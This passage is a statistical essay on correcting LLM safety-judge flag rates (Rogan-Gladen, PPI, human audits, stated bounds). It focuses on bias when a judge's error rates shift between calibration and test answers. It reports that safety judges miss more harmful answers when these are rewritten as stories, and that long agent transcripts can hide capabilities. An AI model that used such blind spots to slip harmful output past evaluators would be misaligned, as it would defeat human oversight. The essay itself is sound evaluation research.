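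The labels for choosing a judge don't have to be as good as those for calibration. They can come from an older model or a single annotator, since a poor choice of judge widens the final interval but doesn't invalidate it. An evaluator can therefore experiment freely on cheap labels, settle on a judge and its prompt, and only then pay for the calibration set.

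## When the judge's errors change between calibration and test

Correcting the judge's flag rate with error rates estimated on calibration answers works only if the judge errs at the same rates on the test answers, which may come from a newer model, a different attack or another kind of request. If the error rates differ, the corrected harm rate is biased, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that bias.

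### What each method needs to stay the same

Rogan-Gladen uses only s and f from the calibration set, so those two rates have to be the same on the test answers. PPI uses the judge's average error, the mean of Ŷ − Y, which equals (1 − θ)f − θ(1 − s). This average depends on the true rate θ as well as on s and f, so it can change even if s and f stay the same.

Suppose the true rate is θ_cal in the calibration set and θ in the test set, with the same s and f in both. In large samples the PPI estimate settles at p − (p_cal − θ_cal). Substituting f + Jθ for each flagged rate shows that this is wrong by

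(1 − J)(θ_cal − θ).

Rogan-Gladen avoids this error because θ_cal doesn't appear in its formula. Lee and colleagues checked this in a simulation that held the test set's true accuracy at 50% and varied the calibration set's from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

In the running example, 23% of the calibration answers are harmful by design, so the methods give very different results.

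| Method | What must be the same in both sets | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The true rate | 23.3% |
| Conditional calibration | The chance that an answer is harmful, given the judge's verdict | 6.0% |
| PPI | The judge's average error | 4.8% |
| Rogan-Gladen | s and f | 1.2% |

Conditional calibration computes the share of harmful answers separately for flagged (103 of 105) and unflagged (19 of 418) calibration answers, then applies those shares to the test set.

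The comparison puts PPI at a disadvantage because PPI is meant for human-labelled answers drawn at random from the test set. Random sampling makes every quantity in the table the same in both sets, apart from chance. Rogan-Gladen's advantage matters when an evaluator reuses old labels, and it then depends on s and f staying the same in the test set. Lee and colleagues consider that realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both sets. Chen and colleagues leave such changes between calibration and test to future work.

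Using the same judge and prompt doesn't guarantee the same s and f, because both are averages over answers. For example, a judge might catch 95% of blunt harmful answers and 50% of those disguised as fiction. Its sensitivity is 84% if 24% of the harmful answers are disguised, but falls to 60% if 77% are, even though it still catches the same share of each type. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that a judge can have different error rates for different AI agents even if it never learns which agent it is grading, because the agents produce different kinds of transcripts.

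### The size of the bias

Let s and f be the rates on the calibration answers, and s′ and f′ the rates on the test answers. The judge flags a share s′θ + f′(1 − θ) of the test set. The evaluator subtracts f and divides by J = s − f, as usual. Subtracting the true rate from the result leaves

bias = [θ(s′ − s) + (1 − θ)(f′ − f)] / J.

Ameur and colleagues prove the same formula for agents' success rates. In the running example, s is 84.4%, f is 0.5% and J is 0.84. With very large samples, the corrected rate would settle at these values:

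| Judge's behaviour on the test answers | True rate 1.2% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.2% | 10% |
| f rises to 2% | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| f falls to 0 | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| s falls by 24 points | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| s and f both rise by 1.5 points | 3.0% | 11.8% |

A change in f shifts the estimated rate by nearly the same amount at any low harm rate. A rise of 1.5 points makes a true rate of 1.2% look more than twice as large, and a true rate of 0.1% look like 1.9%. A change in s has a proportional effect, so the 24-point fall lowers the estimate by 29% whatever the true rate. For rare harms, a small change in f is therefore usually the greater danger. J is unchanged in the last row of the table, so a summary like J can miss a change in the judge's errors.

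As with the raw rate, collecting more judged answers only narrows the interval around the wrong value. With f at 2%, the judge would flag about 99 of 3,300 test answers, and a typical 95% interval would run from 1.9% to 4.0%. By my calculation, the plain interval would contain the true 1.2% about one time in six. With unlimited test answers, it would contain the true rate less than one time in ten, and only when the calibration set had unusually many false alarms.

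The bias formula divides by J, so the same change causes more bias when the judge is weaker. If J were 0.1, a rise of 1.5 points in f would add about 15 points to the estimated harm rate.

### One calibration set for two models

James Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests what happens when evaluators estimate a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another model. The judges read answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. The answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler calibrated each judge on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, which represented an existing model, and applied those error rates to Gemma 3 12B, which represented a new one.

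The study counts correct answers as positive, but wrong answers are treated as positive here to match harmful responses in a safety evaluation. Under this labeling, the judge, Mistral Large, falsely flagged 1% of Qwen's correct biology answers and 25% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Gemma was wrong on 23% of the questions, but the corrected estimate of that rate was 76%. The bias formula accounts for about 46 points of the 52-point gap.

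The corrected estimates ranked the two models in the wrong order. Gemma's true error rate was 4.8 points lower than Qwen's, but the corrected estimate was 33 points higher, with a 95% interval for the difference from 19 to 49 points. With another judge, Gemma 4 31B, the corrected gap was 22 points in the same wrong direction. An evaluator would have done better to use the raw rates, which were wrong by less. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw rate was 13 points higher than Qwen's.

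Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models. This check gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the estimates of J were 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for the difference included zero. The two models had nearly identical error rates, yet the corrected comparison with Mistral Large showed a gap of 9 points, and its interval excluded zero. The check also requires human labels for both models, which the evaluator hoped to avoid collecting by reusing the calibration.

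Separate calibration for each model helped only partly. In biology, the separate Rogan-Gladen estimates gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ estimated the direction of the gap correctly, but three of its four intervals lay entirely above the true gap. All four intervals used the same random split of the questions, so a single unlucky calibration sample could explain all three misses.

### Measurements on safety judges

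Studies of safety judges have found changes similar in size to those on multiple-choice biology questions. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Humans labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels agreed at least 99% of the time. The judges' error rates changed most for the stories.

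| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

At low harm rates, false alarms matter more than the misses the paper emphasises. An evaluator who calibrated the HarmBench classifier on the original answers and then tested a model that answers in stories would subtract 22 points for false alarms when the correct figure is 14. The corrected rate would be zero for any true rate below 16%. The two false-alarm rates come from 50 answers each, so they differ by only four answers. Rewriting every answer is also a more drastic change than most new models would bring. Deliberate manipulation can raise a judge's miss rate much further than an accidental change of style.

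*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has 6,642 labels for answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four safety judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. For plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of answers from a 27B Gemma model.

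The near-chance accuracy applies only to answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, not to a whole evaluation, because humans labelled only those answers. Of these, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless. Most answers to an attack are plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and this selection leaves out nearly all of them. The study is better evidence that error rates vary between models and attacks than of how high they usually are.

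Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight graders label the same 1,800 answers, 900 from each of two models, as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. On the second model's answers, the reference grader labeled 128 as compliant and Llama 3.1 8B labeled none, so Llama's J measured against the reference was zero. The two graders still agreed on 78% of the labels because most of the answers were refusals, and this high agreement concealed Llama's failure to detect compliance.

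Bin Safi's counts also provide a direct test of reusing one model's calibration on another. The grader gpt-oss-20b caught nearly all the compliant answers from both models, but its false positive rate was 9.6% on the first model and 5.8% on the second. Correcting the second model's raw rate of 18.2% with the first model's calibration gives 9.6%, with a plain 95% interval of about 6% to 13%. The reference rate was 14.2%, so the correction replaced an overestimate with a slightly larger underestimate. The reference is also a language model, so these figures show that the graders' disagreement changed between models, but not which grader was right.

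Error rates can also change with the prompt given to the model under test. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied whether models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Across six prompt conditions, an automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 (a combined measure of missed and false detections, with a maximum of 1), but its false positive rate within single conditions ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%. Each condition had only 48 answers, and a test didn't reject the hypothesis that the rates were equal. A larger paired sample gave firmer evidence. The scorer found a 9.3-point difference between two prompts, while the reference labels, again from a language model, showed a 2.3-point difference.

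The judge's prompt matters just as much. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model with twelve versions of its instructions and found harmful-answer rates for DeepSeek V3 ranging from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewording that didn't change the instructions' structure or framing. A calibration is therefore valid only for the exact prompt and judge version it was done with.

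*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its panel of judges misses 16.4% of hazardous answers and flags 37.9% of safe ones. It warns that these errors may vary between attacks, hazards and systems, so they may not cancel in comparisons. These rates give J = 0.46, so a 5-point difference in f between two systems with low harm rates would create a false gap of about 11 points between their corrected rates.

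### Why validation can miss the change

Suppose the judge flags 3.0% of a large test set. The calibrated rates predict this result if 3.0% of the answers are harmful, but a false positive rate of 2% would produce it if only 1.2% were harmful. The flags have the same distribution in both cases, so no statistical test on them can tell the two apart. The flagged rate can indicate that the judge's errors have changed only in extreme cases, when it is below the calibrated f or above the calibrated s.

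Simulated coverage checks can't detect this change either, just as WALDO's check can't detect an error in its simulator. If the judge's f is 2% on the test answers, a simulation that uses the calibrated 0.5% will still show good coverage. An evaluator can simulate other values of s′ and f′ to see how much they can change before coverage becomes poor, but this won't reveal the judge's actual values on the test answers.

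Tests on real data can also be falsely reassuring. Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tested their intervals on Chatbot Arena votes that they had split at random, so the calibration and test sets differed only by chance. Calibrating on some models and testing on one left out would be a harder and more relevant test. Ameur and colleagues quote an analysis of this kind, which they did not rerun, for AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' task attempts. Errors in the corrected success rates ranged from −18.6 to +9.7 points. The three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of transcripts but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Dangerous-capability tests often produce long transcripts, so calibrating on short ones could seriously understate what a model can do.

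### Fresh human labels from the test set

The most dependable remedy is to have humans label a random sample of the test answers, as PPI does, because this requires no assumption about how the judge errs.

The sampling doesn't have to be uniform, provided that the evaluator knows each answer's chance of selection. Let φᵢ be that chance, let Rᵢ be 1 if a human labels answer i and 0 otherwise, and let gᵢ be any guess at the probability that the answer is harmful, made without using its own human label. Ameur and colleagues recommend the estimate

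θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [gᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(Yᵢ − gᵢ)].

On average Rᵢ/φᵢ equals 1, so the guesses cancel and each term has expected value Yᵢ. Poor guesses make the estimate noisier but not biased. In a simulation with four agents, correcting with a single pair of error rates never ranked all four agents correctly, and its intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time. With random human audits, the intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time.

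Humans can reduce the variance by labeling more of the answers whose status is uncertain. In the running example, they could use the same 523 labels to cover all 50 flagged answers and a random 473 of the 3,250 unflagged ones. If the judge's error rates were the same as in calibration, the standard error would be about 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for PPI++ and 0.49 for Rogan-Gladen.

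This design also allows an exact calculation. Suppose 34 of the flagged answers are harmful and none of the 473 unflagged answers checked are. Then at least 1.0% of the 3,300 answers are harmful. By the Clopper-Pearson limit, at most 0.78% of all the unflagged answers are harmful, with 97.5% confidence, so the total is at most 1.8%. Neither bound depends on s or f. A claim about the whole distribution of answers would need a wider interval, because the 3,300 are a sample from it.

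Evaluators have to account for each answer's chance of being selected for human checking. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked its judge on 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers and found 93% agreement with humans. Thirteen of the 14 disagreements were harmful answers that the judge had passed. The paper concludes that its harm rates are mild underestimates, but the error can be large when most answers are unflagged. If the judge flagged 10% of a model's answers and those proportions held for that model, the true rate would be about 22%.

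New labels for every model cost money, and evaluators may also keep labelling until the result looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recomputing an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 answers. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%.

Adding more judges is a poor substitute for human labels. In principle, the correlations between three judges' verdicts are enough to work out the true rate and all the error rates, but only if the judges err independently. False alarms that the judges share look the same as real harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Repeated votes from one judge don't reliably help either. If the judge catches some type of harmful answer 40%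 of the time, a majority of three independent votes catches it 35% of the time.

### Separate error rates for each type of answer

Reusing old labels is safer if the evaluator knows what drives the judge's errors. The evaluator can then estimate s and f separately for other groups of answers, as well as for harm categories. Lee and colleagues suggest separating short answers from long ones and averaging the corrected rates, weighted by each group's share of the test set. A change in the mix of groups then causes no bias, provided that the judge's error rates within each group are stable.

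A related approach reweights the calibration answers to resemble the test answers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of judges used across subject areas, states two conditions for this. Answers with the same features must have the same chance of being positive in both sets, and the calibration set must contain every kind of answer found in the test set.

Finer groups make the first condition more plausible but the second harder to meet. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 groups defined by transcript length, task type and tool use. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the test cases fell in groups with at least five labels of each kind. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the average error was still 7.7 percentage points. A random audit of 12% of the test cases had an average error of about 2 points.

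For groups with too few labels, a valid interval must include every harm rate from 0 to 100%. If 5% of the test answers belong to such groups, the overall interval becomes up to 5 percentage points wider. That extra width may be tolerable for a success rate near 50%, but it can be about five times as large as a harm rate near 1%.

Checking for a change also takes many answers. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two false positive rates of around 20% to 30% requires 292 negative answers for each prompt.

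### Stated bounds on s and f

If new labels are unavailable, the evaluator can state how far s and f might have moved and report every harm rate consistent with those limits. The calculation is the same as for the confidence region R, with stated limits in place of estimated ones. If s lies between s_L and s_U and f between f_L and f_U, the harm rate lies between

(p − f_U)/(s_U − f_U) and (p − f_L)/(s_L − f_L).

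To include sampling error, the evaluator uses the lower confidence limit for p in the first expression and the upper limit in the second. In the running example, letting s range from 60% to 95% and f from 0.25% to 1% gives an interval of 0.1% to 2.9%.

A claim that harm is rare needs only one of the four bounds, the lower limit s_L on the judge's sensitivity. The upper end of the interval for the harm rate is largest when f is zero, where it equals p/s_L. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) derives the same ratio for early coronavirus testing when the people tested are representative. If the upper limit for the flagged rate is 2.0%, a sensitivity of just over 40% is enough to show that the harm rate is below 5%, however many flags are false alarms. The claim that a model sometimes gives harmful answers depends instead on f, and is unsupported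 if f could be as high as 1.1%, the lower limit for p.

The interval has 95% coverage only if the bounds on s and f are correct, and the judge's flags can't confirm that they are. Ameur and colleagues make the same point about their bound on the dependence between judges, which has to come from outside the data. The range of s and f across earlier models and styles is a reasonable source for the bounds on s and f, though a new model can always fall outside that range. I still prefer this interval to one that assumes s and f don't change, because readers can see the bounds and disagree with them.

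### When the human labels are disputed

All these remedies treat the human label as correct, but people disagree about borderline answers. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 answers. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. They agreed on 92.6% of the answers, which implies that both marked the same 93 as harmful. The harm rate is therefore 15.3% or 9.8%, depending on whose labels are used. The 5.5-point gap is more than twice the sampling margin of about 2.2 points, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

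The judge in that study marked 163 answers and agreed with the first person more than the second person did. That may only mean the judge and the first person use a similar threshold.

At low harm rates, a few labelling mistakes can change the result. If the two false alarms among the 401 harmless calibration answers were really harmful answers that the labellers had misread, the estimate of f would be zero and the corrected harm rate would rise from 1.2% to 1.8%. Labelling a random sample of test answers has the same problem. If labellers wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless answers as harmful, a true rate of 0.1% will look like 0.6%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a review of 90 labels found 95% agreement on whether answers were harmful, which is good enough for most purposes but not for measuring rates near 1%.

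A second reader can catch careless mistakes, but disagreement about the standard needs a different treatment. When harm is rare, it takes little work to recheck every answer the first reader marked harmful. Harmful answers that the first reader marked harmless are harder to find, because they are scattered among thousands of harmless ones.

When human labellers apply different standards, adding more labellers won't resolve the disagreement. In Bin Safi's study, human labellers agreed with the reference grader on fewer than half of the answers it had labelled evasive. The evaluator can write a more specific rule, or report a separate rate and interval for each standard.

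If we roughly know the labellers' own error rates, we can account for them in the calculation. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the possible values of a medical test's sensitivity and specificity when the reference test makes mistakes, then uses them to bound the disease rate. Sensitivity and specificity are linked, so they can't both take their most extreme values at once. Accounting for this gives narrower bounds on the disease rate than treating them separately.
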